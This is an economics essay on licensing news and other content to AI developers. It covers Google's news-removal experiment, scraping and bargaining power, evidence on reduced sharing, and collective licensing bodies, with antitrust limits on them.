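For Facebook, they started with Meta's $53 billion in advertising revenue from the United States and Canada in 2022. They attributed 59% of this to Facebook and 94% of that to the United States. From survey data, they estimated that Americans spent 13.2% of their Facebook time on news, so they counted about $3.8 billion as revenue from news and assigned half, or $1.9 billion, to publishers.

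The estimate for Google starts with about $57 billion in American search advertising revenue. A Swiss survey suggested that at least half of searches are for information, and that results from news publishers account for 70% of what users want from those searches. Multiplying these shares gives 35% of search revenue, or about $20 billion. Half of that is $10 billion. The top of the estimated range, $12 billion, comes from raising the share of information searches to 60%.

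The argument for an equal split rests on Nash's theory and on six contracts for news content from 1997 to 2007, in which the supplier got 40% to 50% of the revenue. Six old contracts between mostly small companies are weak evidence for a payment of this size. But the split matters less than the amount being divided. Google would still owe $6 billion or more if publishers got 30% instead of 50%.

In Nash's theory, the parties divide only what they would lose without a deal. Holder and colleagues divided all the revenue connected with news. This is correct only if that revenue would disappear without news, so they had to assume that news is a "must-have" for platforms. But a report funded by Meta concluded that other posts can easily replace news on Facebook.

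Two members of the team defended the estimate in Poynter with the example of two neighboring apartments worth $2 million and $4 million. If the combined apartment would be worth $15 million, they argued, the owners should split the extra $9 million equally. The example is sound, but it subtracts what each apartment is worth on its own. Applying the same method to Google would mean subtracting what it would still earn from people who search for news if it had no news to show them.

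Publishers would also lose readers without a deal. The defenders accept deducting half of what publishers earn from clicks, but they don't expect this to change their conclusion.

### Google's experiment

According to Holder and colleagues, the ideal way to value news would be to remove it for a random group of users and see how much profits fell, but they considered this impractical. Google ran such a test a year later. From November 2024 to January 2025, it removed 13,409 press websites from its results for 1% of users in eight European countries. A Paris court suspended a similar test Google had planned in France, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *Paris court suspends Google test limiting users’ news access*.

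In *Our experiment on the value of European news content*, Liu (2025) reports that daily users of Google's web search fell by 0.8%. Revenue from search ads didn't fall measurably, and the margin of error rules out a loss of more than about 0.5%. Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles, lost 2% of its revenue, but it is a small part of the business. Google later had an outside firm, Coalfire, check the experiment, and Liu reports that the firm confirmed the setup and the calculations.

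The table applies three measures of the importance of news to the same $57 billion and assigns half to publishers. The second measure is the share of American searches, in a panel of 130,000 devices, that were about news and media.

| Measure | Share | Payment to American publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of what users want from search | 35% | $10 billion a year |
| Searches about news and media | 2.4% | $680 million a year |
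| Largest revenue loss consistent with Google's experiment | 0.5% | $140 million a year |

*Google news revenue research 'self serving', 'pure propaganda' say industry experts* (Maher, 2025) collected objections to the experiment. Google didn't tell users that it had removed anything, so they had no reason to try another search engine. It also left in news from outside Europe. Infobae, an Argentine news site, was among the five websites that gained the most clicks, so some users evidently found other news to read.

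Thomas Höppner, a lawyer who is suing Google on behalf of British publishers, argued that the result only confirms Google's monopoly, because users had nowhere else to go. That is a good reason not to treat the result as a fair price, but it is still useful for predicting a price, because a company whose users have nowhere else to go loses little by dropping the news. If Google removed news for everyone, however, more users might leave because they would hear about it.

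Google pays more than its experiment would suggest. The economist Hal Singer, quoted in Poynter, put its payments at about 1.7% of its search revenue in Canada and 4.1% in Australia. The more likely explanation is that Google was paying to avoid arbitration and stricter laws, though it may also get some benefit from news that doesn't show up in ten weeks of ad sales.

### How AI developers differ

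A platform that drops a newspaper loses a link and can fill the space with something else, whereas an AI developer can't train on the newspaper's articles or use them to answer questions without a deal, unless it can scrape them.

The threat to drop a publisher is also weaker when an AI developer makes it. Axel Springer gave in because Google was sending it a large share of its readers. Most AI developers send publishers few readers, so a publisher loses little besides the fee if talks fail.

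If scraping were impossible, publishers would therefore be in a better position with AI developers than they were with platforms. In the example at the start of this section, the newspaper would have had to pay the platform $15,000 for its links. In the earlier licensing example, the developer pays the publisher $55,000 when it can't scrape, but only $10,000 when it can scrape and the publisher can't sue.

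The two defenders of the American estimate argue in Poynter that publishers have an even stronger claim against AI developers than against platforms, because a chatbot can't report on current affairs without using news. Their argument largely holds for publishers as a group, but not for a single newspaper whose stories others also report.

AI developers would also respond differently from Meta to a law like Australia's 2021 code. Meta could escape such a law only by blocking news, which users and publishers noticed at once. An AI developer could refuse to pay and quietly keep using articles it had already scraped, and the publisher might have trouble proving it.

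## Is a low price a problem that needs a remedy?

If scraping cuts the price of a license from $55,000 to $30,000, the publisher loses $25,000 and the developer gains the same amount. Society as a whole is no poorer, because the text still exists and the developer still uses it. A low price makes society poorer only if publishers respond by producing less or by hiding their work from people who could use it. Many people would still call the lower price unfair, especially if the publisher is struggling and the developer is rich.

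Researchers have found that some people share less once AI developers use their work, but they haven't shown that low license prices are the reason. The case for a remedy is stronger for small publishers that lose readers and can't get a deal than for large publishers that get a disappointing price.

### When does the price change what publishers write?

Suppose a newspaper's business section earns $80,000 a year from readers before any developer uses it. The table adds the results of the earlier licensing example, in which a developer's use of the text costs the publisher $10,000 in revenue from readers.

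| Situation | License fee | Section's income after lost readers |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can't scrape | $55,000 | $125,000 |
| The developer can scrape, and the newspaper can sue | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| The developer can scrape, and the newspaper can't sue | $10,000 | $80,000 |
| The developer scrapes without a deal, and the newspaper can't sue | None | $70,000 |

If the section costs $60,000 a year to produce, the publisher keeps it open in every row, and the license fee only determines who gets the money. If it costs $110,000, the publisher keeps it open only when the developer can't scrape. Closing it would be a waste, because it is worth $100,000 to the developer on top of what it earns from readers. The developer might pay extra to keep it open, but if several developers use the section, each would prefer that another pay.

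If the section costs $75,000, even the lowest fee in the table is enough to keep it open, and it closes only if there is no deal. Failing to reach a deal can therefore do more harm than agreeing to a low fee.

The price of a license probably has little effect on what the largest publishers write. News Corp's licenses with OpenAI and Meta bring in about 1% of its revenue, so doubling both prices would add only about another 1%.

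### Do people share less once AI developers use their work?

The clearest evidence comes from Unsplash, a site where photographers share pictures for free. In 2020 it released 25,000 images for training commercial AI systems. Christian Peukert and four colleagues compared photographers whose pictures were in this dataset with those whose pictures weren't. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release. Afterwards, the photographers in the dataset uploaded around 40% fewer new images than the others and were more likely to leave the site, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary by Esade, the business school where one of the researchers works.

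Professionals reacted more strongly than casual photographers, and the drop in uploads grew after August 2022, when image generators became widely available. The researchers estimate that after three years, the site's new images were about 4% less varied and 2.5% more repetitive than they would have been without the release.

This doesn't show that the photographers took fewer pictures, and their activity on Instagram didn't change significantly. They were also three times more likely than others to join Unsplash+, a paid service that keeps images out of AI training. They seem to have kept their work away from a site that gave it to AI developers, which is still a loss to the site's users.

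It also doesn't show what would happen if license prices fell. The photographers were already giving their pictures away, so the release didn't take any license income from them. They may have disliked not being asked, or feared competition from image generators. A newspaper that has to publish to stay in business would probably react less.

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, has a different problem. Weekly posts fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) estimates that ChatGPT reduced posting by 15.6%, based on a comparison with similar Russian and Chinese sites and two mathematics sites, where ChatGPT should have had less effect. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites a later estimate of 25%.

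Programmers now ask far fewer easy questions. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) reports that basic questions made up about 33% of their questions before generative AI and only 6.7% three years later. Society loses little when somebody asks a chatbot an easy question and gets a correct answer. But these percentages don't show whether programmers also ask fewer difficult questions, which future models could learn more from.

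Any decline on Reddit was smaller. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares communities whose questions a chatbot can answer directly with control communities and rules out a decline of more than 3.4%.

Charging AI developers more would do little to reverse Stack Overflow's decline. Programmers presumably left because ChatGPT answered their questions faster. A license fee would go to the site's owner and wouldn't give programmers a reason to come back.

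### Readers who no longer visit

Publishers that depend on advertising have a more direct problem, since readers who settle for an AI answer don't see the ads. Law professor Frank Fagan cites a June 2025 Wall Street Journal report that HuffPost, Business Insider and the Washington Post had lost half or more of their visits from search over three years. That period began before ChatGPT's release, so AI may not explain all of the decline.

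A better license price might not make up for these losses. Suppose a small site earns $200,000 a year from advertising and loses 20% of it, or $40,000, to AI answers. If its archive is worth $1,000 to a developer, the site could recover at most $1,000 from a license, even with all the bargaining power. It would do better to keep its new articles out of AI answers, provided readers couldn't get the same information elsewhere.

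### The case for leaving prices alone

People would write a great deal without any money from AI developers. Fagan points out that universities pay academics a salary that hardly depends on how much they publish, that federal agencies have a legal duty to release data, and that almost 250,000 volunteers maintain Wikipedia. Paying for such text would produce little more of it. If every site could collect a fee, some that are now open to everyone might put up barriers to qualify, which would make text harder to get.

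Licensing costs could also protect the largest AI developers from new rivals. A developer that buys training rights for a fixed sum pays the same however many customers it has. If the licenses cost $500 million a year, a developer with 100 million customers pays $5 per customer, while a start-up with one million pays $500. ProMarket predicts that licensing will leave fewer major publishers controlling the supply of text and fewer major AI companies controlling the demand. Customers could then face higher prices and slower progress.

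The strength of this argument depends on how publishers charge. ASCAP took a percentage of each radio station's revenue, so a small station paid less than a large one. An AI start-up on similar terms would owe little until it had customers, though it would still need lawyers to negotiate with hundreds of publishers.

Scraping has its own risks for a start-up. Ross Intelligence copied without a license and shut down because of the cost of the lawsuit that followed, whereas Anthropic could afford to pay $1.5 billion and stay in business. Unclear law may therefore keep out more new companies than a modest license fee would.

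### Deciding who was harmed afterwards

Gans uses a mathematical model to weigh the supply of new work against the quality of AI. In the model, many creators each choose the quality of their work, and one AI developer chooses the quality of its product. Training on the creators' work makes a good product cheaper to build. But it also lets some users get a creator's work from the product without paying the creator, which Gans calls leakage. Nobody knows how much leakage each creator will suffer until the product is on sale.

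Gans assumes that negotiation is impossible, so under full copyright protection the developer uses none of the works, and creators make work as good as they would have without AI. Without protection, the developer uses all the works and builds a better product, but creators put in less effort because they expect to lose sales. If average leakage is 20%, the quality of their work is 20% lower.

Let r be average leakage, and let γ measure how much the creators' work reduces the cost of training. With the specific functions that Gans uses as an example, no protection is better for society than full protection if:

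γ > r² / (2(1 − r))

When leakage is 20%, the work's usefulness for training (γ) has to be only 0.025 to justify letting the developer take it for free. When leakage is 80%, γ has to be 1.6, which is 64 times as high.

Gans proposes a third rule, under which the developer can train on all creators' work and a court decides afterwards who was harmed. A creator whose leakage exceeds a threshold can claim its full lost profit, and the others get nothing. Creators then have less to fear from leakage. Gans finds that this rule is better for society than no protection. If the threshold is low enough, it is also better than full protection, as long as the damages don't make the AI product unprofitable.

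Gans likens this rule to fair use, but under American law a developer that wins on fair use owes nothing, and one that loses may owe statutory damages unrelated to the owner's actual loss. His rule also works only if courts can measure harm cheaply. The authors who sued Meta offered no evidence of market harm, and a website that had lost $3,000 wouldn't spend $5,000 to prove the loss.

The assumption that negotiation is impossible matters even more. Without negotiation, a developer can't buy the text it needs, which makes full protection look harmful. Gans notes that in another of his models, where the parties can negotiate, copyright protection can be desirable, especially if the developer trains after making deals. He also accepts that negotiation may be possible for retrieval, where it is easier to tell whose text a system uses. His argument against full protection therefore applies much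 better to training on millions of small websites than to using live news from a large publisher.

### When payment replaces customers

Payment for training can cause creators to lose their customers, even when it raises their incomes. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform like Shutterstock, which sells photographers' pictures and also lets customers generate pictures with AI trained on the photographers' work.

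The model has two creators, one better than the other. Customers have different tastes, so each creator's pictures suit some customers better than others. The AI can give every customer exactly the right picture. The platform sets one price for both creators' pictures and another for AI pictures. Each creator gets a share of the revenue from her own sales. A creator who can't cover her costs leaves the platform and takes her training data with her.

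If the platform doesn't pay for training, the weaker creator can cover her costs only by selling pictures. The platform wants to keep her data, so it holds down the price of creators' pictures until she has enough customers to stay.

If the law makes the platform share its AI revenue with creators who supply training data, the weaker creator can live on her share. The platform no longer needs anyone to buy her pictures, so it raises their price, and her customers switch to AI pictures, which bring in more money per sale.

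The table applies Luo and colleagues' formulas to one of their numerical examples, in which creators get 30% of revenue. It assumes 1,000 customers and treats one unit of price in the model as $10. Customers' gains are what the pictures are worth to them, minus what they pay and the loss from any mismatch with their tastes.

| | No payment for training | Compulsory payment |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $3.51 | $6.25 |
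| Price of an AI picture | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Customers of the weaker creator | 49 | 0 |
| Customers of the better creator | 349 | 75 |
| Customers of the AI | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income after costs | $0 | $712 |
| Better creator's income after costs | $277 | $814 |
| Platform's profit | $4,289 | $3,889 |
| Customers' gains | $621 | $28 |
| Total gains | $5,187 | $5,443 |

Both creators earn more even though they lose most of their customers. Customers lose nearly all their gains because the creators' pictures become more expensive and the platform charges them the full amount an AI picture is worth to them. Total gains still rise by about 5% because more people get exactly the picture they want. If the AI took a lot of effort to use, the weaker creator would keep some of her customers.

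This result applies mainly to marketplaces where one company sells both products. OpenAI doesn't set the price of a newspaper subscription, so it couldn't raise that price to drive readers away. The creators in the model also can't choose the quality of their work, so the model can't show whether payment would lead to better pictures.

The model also assumes that a creator who leaves takes her training data with her. A newspaper can't take back a copied archive, so developers have less reason than the model's platform to keep their supplier in business.

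### Fagan's three-part test

Fagan would limit any remedy to text that society is likely to lose without one. He thinks licensing rules are warranted only if three conditions hold:

- The text has demonstrable value for training AI.
- The publisher earns so little that it would be rational to withdraw the text unless developers pay.
- Voluntary licensing fails, for example because negotiating costs too much.

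Fagan contrasts Gearspace, a forum for sound engineers, with the New York Times. Gearspace contains decades of technical discussion that would be hard to replace for a developer who wanted a model to help people produce music. The forum's income is stable for now, but it has few other sources of money and depends on volunteers. Fagan therefore places it near the group at risk, for which he proposes a standard license as a fallback.

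The Times also has valuable text, but it doesn't meet the other two conditions. It has subscribers and several other sources of income, and it has negotiated a license with Amazon. Fagan sees its decision to block AI crawlers as an attempt to get a better price rather than a sign that it may stop publishing.

The test rightly doesn't treat a low price as a problem in itself. But it sorts whole publishers into groups, so it can miss cuts at publishers that stay open. The Times would survive without money from AI developers, but it might close a foreign bureau, just as the newspaper in the first example would drop a business section that cost $110,000. Fagan thinks licensing income is unlikely to affect what the Times publishes. That is plausible while Amazon's payments are about 1% of the Times's revenue, but it would be less plausible if chatbots began to replace subscriptions.

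Gearspace also raises the question of whom to pay. A license fee could keep the site online, but its members write the posts for free. If they reacted like the Unsplash photographers, some might post less once they learned that the owner was selling their advice to AI developers.

### Which facts would settle the question?

It would be most useful to know how much more publishers write when they earn more from licenses. Google's payments of C$100 million a year to Canadian news outlets might provide evidence. A researcher could compare how many reporters were later employed by outlets that narrowly qualified for a share and by outlets that narrowly missed out. If the money mostly paid for reporters, low license prices probably reduce reporting, but if it mostly went to shareholders, the price of a license is largely a question of fairness.

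Researchers would need to know how many small sites have closed or blocked crawlers because of AI, and whether a fee would have prevented this. A site that moves behind a paywall still serves its subscribers, so counting it as lost would exaggerate the harm.

Developers could measure how much they would lose without text from audio forums. They could train two small models, one with that text and one without, and ask both how to fix a bad recording. If the answers were equally good, Gearspace would fail Fagan's first condition, even if its finances were fragile.

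The entry-barrier argument depends on how large license fees are relative to a start-up's other costs. If licenses made up 2% of the cost of building a competitive model, they would keep few rivals out, but at 40%, a fixed fee could seriously damage competition and leave publishers with fewer developers to sell to.

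## Would collective licensing raise the price?

Collective licensing would probably raise the price of news, because a developer could no longer play one newspaper off against another. But as long as developers can scrape for free, the increase would be modest. Small publishers have the most to gain, since many now get no deal. The largest publishers may do better alone, and antitrust law limits how far the rest can cooperate.

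### When do publishers gain by bargaining together?

*Bilateral Monopolies and Incentives for Merger* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) models two competing firms that each buy from their own supplier. The suppliers gain by merging if the firms' products are substitutes, which customers can use in place of each other, and lose if the products are complements, which are worth more together. Much the same logic applies to two publishers that sell to one developer.

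Suppose two newspapers cover the same city. Either one's text alone is worth $80,000 to a developer, and both together are worth $100,000. Licensing costs the newspapers nothing, the developer can't scrape their text, and the two sides of any negotiation split the gains from a deal equally. If the newspapers negotiate separately and each expects the other to sign, each adds only $20,000 to the value the developer already expects to have. Each newspaper gets half of that, or $10,000, for a total of $20,000. If they negotiate together, the developer gets neither newspaper's text without a deal, so the newspapers get half of the full $100,000, or $50,000 between them.

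Suppose that two publishers each own half of a medical encyclopedia. One half alone is worth 20 to an AI developer, and the whole is worth 100, so each publisher adds 80 to the value of the other's half. If they negotiate separately and each gets half of the value it adds, each gets 40, for a total of 80. If they negotiated together, they would get only half of 100, or 50, because they could no longer each threaten to withhold their half separately.

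Scraping lowers all these numbers. If scraping supplies 80% of the value and the publishers can't sue, a newspaper can withhold only 4 of the 20 it adds by refusing a license, and it gets half of that 4, or 2. The table shows the publishers' combined income.

| | Separate negotiations | Joint negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers, no scraping | 20 | 50 |
| Newspapers, scraping supplies 80% of the value | 4 | 10 |
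| Encyclopedia halves, no scraping | 80 | 50 |
| Encyclopedia halves, scraping supplies 80% of the value | 16 | 10 |

Negotiating together multiplies the newspapers' income by two and a half, whether or not the developer can scrape for free. If the developer can scrape, negotiating together raises their income by only 6, from 4 to 10. Ending free scraping would raise it by 16, from 4 to 20, even if the newspapers kept negotiating separately.

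The gain from pooling grows with the number of substitutes. In the earlier example of ten newspapers that cover the same events, losing one would cost a developer $1 million and losing all ten would cost it $50 million. With equal bargaining weights, the newspapers would earn $5 million in total from separate deals and $25 million from a joint one. A publisher with exclusive reporting gains much less from pooling because the developer has no substitute for that reporting.

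The form of the contract also matters. Milliou and Petrakis (2005), in *Upstream Horizontal Mergers, Bargaining, Vertical Contracts*, found that suppliers to competing firms prefer to stay independent if they bargain over a fixed fee plus a price per unit, instead of a price per unit alone. Publishers that charge several rival developers both a fixed fee and a price per unit can't assume that the simple result holds.

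*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about pooling, based on copyright law. It suggests that under rules that protect collections of works as well as single works, a license from a group could cost more than all the individual licenses combined.

### How a collective changes the disagreement point

A collective can also make it costlier for a developer to go without a license. Suppose 100 publishers like the one in the running example would each win damages of 20 on average by suing, and a lawsuit costs each side 500. No publisher would sue alone, but together they would spend 500, or 5 each, to win 2,000 on average. The scraping formula then gives a price of 30 for each license, compared with 10 for a publisher that can't sue.

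A collective can charge its members for the lawyers needed to sue. Publishers could share a lawsuit without one, but each would be tempted to let the others pay for a ruling that helps everyone. The Danish press collective, DPCMO, is suing OpenAI and LinkedIn. According to the Reuters Institute, it alleges that OpenAI trained on Danish articles until at least summer 2024 and gave publishers no way to opt out until at least summer 2023.

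Blocking works better when substitutes do it together. In the example of the two city newspapers, a collective that can't keep out scrapers gets 10. If one newspaper blocks them completely, the developer can still scrape the other and get 80% of 80, or 64. A joint license then adds 36, and the collective gets half of that, or 18. If both block, it gets 50. The first block therefore raises the collective's payment by 8, and the second raises it by 32. DPCMO has arranged for its members to opt in easily to blocking and monitoring tools from Cloudflare and TollBit.

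A collective might also improve its members' chances in court. ProMarket points out that the feasibility of licensing may affect whether training is fair use. In the running example, if an easily available license raised the publisher's chance of winning from 40% to 50%, expected damages would rise from 20 to 25, and the price from 30 to 35. This effect is uncertain because the judges in the Anthropic and Meta cases refused to count lost training fees as harm.

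For a small publisher, the main benefit may simply be sharing legal costs. In the earlier example of an archive worth $1,000, scraping left gains of only $200 from a license, too little to pay for much legal work. If 1,000 such publishers shared one contract that cost $20,000 to negotiate, each would pay $20. Splitting the remaining $180 equally with the developer would leave each publisher $90 ahead. That is a tiny sum, but a publisher negotiating alone would get nothing. According to *Panel 6* (Tushnet, 2026), the law professor Daniel Gervais told a symposium in April that a reproduction right is "sterile" if arranging a license costs more than the license is worth.

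### Bargaining against a single large buyer

Dai and colleagues favor collective bargaining for a different reason. In their model, one developer faces many creators and must pay for all the work it uses. The developer wants the best possible answer to a user's question, and each creator's work is an imperfect estimate of that answer. Some of the error is specific to the creator, who can reduce it with more effort. The rest comes from a common trend or bias that affects creators to different degrees. A creator is original if it barely affects her work.

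The developer sets a price for each unit of effort. Suppose each hour of an original creator's work adds $100 to the developer's revenue. Her first hour costs her almost nothing, and each further hour costs her $1 more than the one before. Society does best if she works 100 hours, because the cost of another hour then equals the $100 it adds. But to get that much work, the developer would have to pay $100 for every hour, which would leave it no profit. It makes the most money by paying $50 an hour. She then works 50 hours, and the developer earns $50 on each.

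Low prices discourage original creators more than creators who follow the trend. Ten reports of the same resignation are worth little more than one, so even the socially best amount of effort from trend followers is small, and the developer gains little by buying less of it. In a very large market made up only of trend followers, creators make about 79% of the socially best effort, compared with 50% for the original creator. Dai and colleagues call this difference in effort the originality penalty, which doesn't mean that original work earns less per unit.

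Both percentages arise because the developer must raise the price of every unit to buy one more, so extra effort costs it twice what it costs the creator. The value of an original creator's extra effort is constant, so doubling its cost halves the amount of effort. For trend followers, the value of extra effort is inversely proportional to the square of total effort. Doubling the cost therefore halves the cube of effort, which reduces effort by only 21%.

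Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that represents all the creators and divides the gains with the developer according to Nash's bargaining solution. The intermediary pays creators the full value of each extra unit of effort, then uses fixed payments or deductions to divide the gains. In the example, it would pay the creator $100 an hour for 100 hours, minus a fixed $2,500. The table assumes equal bargaining weights, an intermediary that costs nothing to run, and no income for either side without a deal.

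| | Developer sets the price | Intermediary negotiates |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 50 | 100 |
| Payment to the creator | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| Creator's income after costs | $1,250 | $2,500 |
| Developer's profit | $2,500 | $2,500 |

The creator's income doubles and the developer loses nothing, because the new contract pays for useful work that the old price discouraged. When there are many creators, those who add more to the data's combined value get larger shares.

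The intermediary needs to know how hard each creator works, how original her work is, what it costs her, and what she could earn elsewhere. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that no real intermediary is likely to know all this and offer the design as a benchmark rather than a finished policy. A real collective would have to ask its members for this information, and every member would have a reason to describe their own work as original.

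Scraping would also hurt this intermediary, because it raises what the developer earns without a deal. If scraping old work would earn the developer $3,000, the gains from a deal in the example would fall from $5,000 to $2,000, and the creator's income would fall from $2,500 to $1,000.

In a version of the model that runs over time, the shortage of original work gets worse. As AI improves, ordinary creators rely on it more and their work becomes more alike. The developer then offers a lower price, which may drive original creators away, and the AI cannot improve past a certain level on repetitive text alone, however much of it there is. This result depends on the developer paying everybody the same price. If it could tell who was original, it could pay those creators enough to stay.

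### Which collectives have found customers?

Yahoo became the first commercial partner of the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) in November 2026. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the ILC as a nonprofit led by publishers. Yahoo will pay for the articles its AI answer tool, Scout, uses through the ILC. *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー* (久遠, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 media brands and publishers take part and that the ILC offers AI companies a single blanket license.

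The ILC's payments depend on how a product uses an article and whether it credits the publisher. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) quotes an example in which checking a fact against an article earns less than displaying detailed election results with credit to the Associated Press.

The consulting firm Mather Economics estimates that collective licensing could be worth 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue, as 久遠 reports. That looks very optimistic. Radio networks paid ASCAP less than 3% of their revenue after the 1941 boycott, even though they couldn't legally play its songs for free. Yahoo is an unusually willing customer because it runs a news portal that needs publishers' cooperation, so a license with OpenAI or Google would be much stronger evidence that collectives can raise prices.

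The RSL Collective lets its members withdraw particular content, or refuse a license to a particular AI company, at any time, though its licensing plan wasn't yet active when the Reuters Institute described it. The collective also hopes to represent national collectives abroad, so that a developer could license news from several countries at once.

Three British organizations representing authors and publishers announced an opt-in license for books, journals and magazines. It covers training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) and retrieval, according to Mondaq's *UK's Collective Licensing Initiative Aims to Harmonize AI and Copyright Law*. The Copyright Clearance Center has introduced a collective AI license in the United States, and the Swedish music organization STIM announced one for songs in September 2025. But in a 2025 survey by the Council of the European Union,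 cited in Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, governments reported that such licenses for AI training were still rare in the EU.

Denmark is the best test of whether collective bargaining alone is enough to make AI developers pay. DPCMO represents almost the whole Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster, so a developer can't easily switch to another Danish newspaper. It has signed with ProRata to build a chatbot that uses only licensed text, but it had no deal with OpenAI or most other major AI companies when the Reuters Institute reported on it. DPCMO's chief executive, Karen Rønde, said that OpenAI and Google didn't dispute having trained on Danish articles but wouldn't pay for them.

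This fits the worked example, in which a united group still gets little as long as developers can scrape. Denmark is also a small market, and a developer may fear that paying one country's publishers would encourage publishers elsewhere to ask for payment. DPCMO might still get a good price if it wins in court. For now, its members have given up the chance of individual deals like those of Le Monde and Axel Springer.

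British publishers have chosen a looser form of cooperation. The BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian and others founded SPUR to develop shared technical standards and a licensing framework, which may make blocking and licensing cheaper. But its members still make their own deals, so they can undercut one another.

### Who would get the money?

Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, doubts that collective licensing for AI training is feasible. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026) summarizes her 2026 article, in which she argues that large publishers may be able to license their work, but that transaction costs are too high for collective licensing to work for individual authors without some intervention.

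One difficulty is identifying who owns the rights. Samuelson (2025), in *Generative AI*, asks whether a developer would need permission from everyone who has ever posted anything online. Even for a published book, the training rights could belong to the author or the publisher, depending on a contract that neither wrote with AI in mind. Newspapers have less trouble, because American employers normally own what their staff write, but they would still have to work out who owns freelance articles, photographs and agency stories.

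A collective that tried to pay the whole web would probably fail. If it divided $1 billion a year among 100 million websites, each would get $10, which might not cover the cost of checking who owns the site. If it divided the same sum among 10,000 professional publishers, each would get $100,000. Samuelson's warning that transaction costs would exceed the payouts is therefore convincing for the whole web, but not for professional publishers. Britain's Publishers' Licensing Services keeps a little over 5% of the money it handles for its members, according to Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies*.

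Samuelson also observes that nobody knows how much each text contributes to a general-purpose model, which is a serious problem for licensing training data. Retrieval is easier to measure because a developer can record which articles it fetched. ProRata, for example, calculates how much of each answer came from each publisher. Such a calculation can still be wrong, since one sentence may matter more than ten paragraphs.

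For training, a collective would need a cruder rule, such as paying by the word, which would encourage publishers to produce more words, perhaps with AI. It would also have to settle whether training counts as one use or many. In *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*, Stephens, who supports licensing, lists that question among Samuelson's earlier objections. A flat annual fee would avoid the question, as a radio station's blanket license did.

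Even perfect tracing wouldn't settle how to divide the money. Luo and colleagues compare two ways for a platform to share its AI revenue among creators. Equal shares can keep a creator on the platform even if her work adds little to the AI. Shares based on contribution give more to the better creator but may pay the other too little to stay.

A publishers' collective would also have to choose between paying members by contribution and paying them equally. Suppose it has $1 million to divide between two newspapers, one of which contributed 95% of the useful text. If it pays by contribution, the smaller newspaper gets $50,000. If it pays equally, the larger one gets $500,000 and may leave if a developer offers it $600,000. Dai and colleagues' rule of paying for contributions would therefore help keep the largest members, but do less for the small publishers that most need a collective.

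### Why the largest publishers may stay out

Developers have good reason to pay a large publisher to stay out of a collective. Suppose the city has a third, equally good newspaper. One newspaper is worth 80 to the developer, two are worth 95, and all three are worth 100. If the three negotiate together, they get 50, or about 17 each. Now suppose the developer offers one of them 20 to sign alone. Once it has signed, the other two add only 20 in value, and they get 10 between them. The developer pays 30 in total instead of 50, and the newspaper that signed alone gets 20 instead of about 17.

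OpenAI's apparent practice of signing one publisher per country would have this effect, whatever the reason for it. A collective could protect itself by forbidding members to make their own deals. But A Media Operator notes that members of Publishers' Licensing Services can still license directly, and members of SPUR can too. Wolters Kluwer concludes that voluntary collectives lack bargaining power because the major AI companies can deal directly with the largest suppliers.

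Sag, the law professor who doubts that any single text adds much to a model, objects that a collective licensing organization modeled on ASCAP would pay large owners that already have access deals "and almost no one else". That is likely if the organization divides training money by volume. But the ILC's payments depend on use, so a small newspaper could earn something whenever Yahoo's tool uses its reporting.

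Another reason for a publisher to stay out of a collective is that developers want the files as well as permission. In Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026), a conference transcript, Samuelson says of developers, "They don't think they need rights. They think they need data." Publishers have the files, whereas a licensing organization can often only grant permission. A collective that also ran a fast, clean feed of its members' articles would have more to sell, and a developer couldn't replace the feed just by winning a fair use case.

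### Antitrust law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing on prices. According to Silicon Flatirons, Samuelson said that publishers and the Authors Guild think they need an antitrust exemption before they can jointly set prices for training. Dai and colleagues agree that their intermediary would probably need one, and note that the official licensing systems in American copyright law generally include such exemptions.

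In the first example, the two newspapers' income rises from 20 to 50 because they stop competing, which is also the part of the arrangement most likely to be illegal. A collective could avoid much of that risk by letting each member set its own price, as the Copyright Clearance Center did for photocopying. The newspapers would still save on legal fees, but they would have to compete again. An agreement to block the same developer until it pays would also be risky, because it could look like a boycott. Joint lawsuits are safer, because competitors can generally sue together under American law as long as their case isn't a sham.

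Publishers can argue that a blanket license is a different product from separate licenses, as the Supreme Court accepted for music. They can also argue that they need to match the power of a few enormous buyers. Dai and colleagues' model supports the economics of this second argument, since their intermediary increases the amount of work people produce instead of restricting it. But courts don't usually allow sellers to fix prices just because the buyer is powerful, so publishers would be safer with an antitrust exemption from Congress. Samuelson considers Congress too dysfunctional to create a compulsory license, and a narrower antitrust bill might well stall there too.

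An exemption could also let a collective of every newspaper in a country charge more than a start-up could afford. ASCAP's history suggests a compromise in which members may negotiate together but must license any developer that applies. A court would settle disputes over the fee, which would limit how much the publishers could gain from cooperating.

### Including publishers that never joined

An extended collective license would bring in small publishers that have never heard of the collective or don't have time to join. The developer would get a more complete catalog and protection from more lawsuits, so it should be willing to pay more.

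Extending the collective's license to nonmembers by law could also keep its price from falling sharply when one newspaper hasn't joined. In the three-newspaper example, a collective of two gets only 10 if the developer has a separate license with the third. If the law adds the third newspaper to the collective's license, the collective can ask for 50 on behalf of all three. But the third newspaper can still opt out, and the developer would pay it to do so. The extension therefore helps when publishers stay out through inattention, but does little when the developer makes them a better offer.

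The EU lets member states create extended licenses, but only in well-defined areas where asking every owner for permission would be too burdensome. "All text used to train AI" might be too broad. A license for one country's newspapers would be more likely to qualify, especially if one organization already represented most of them.

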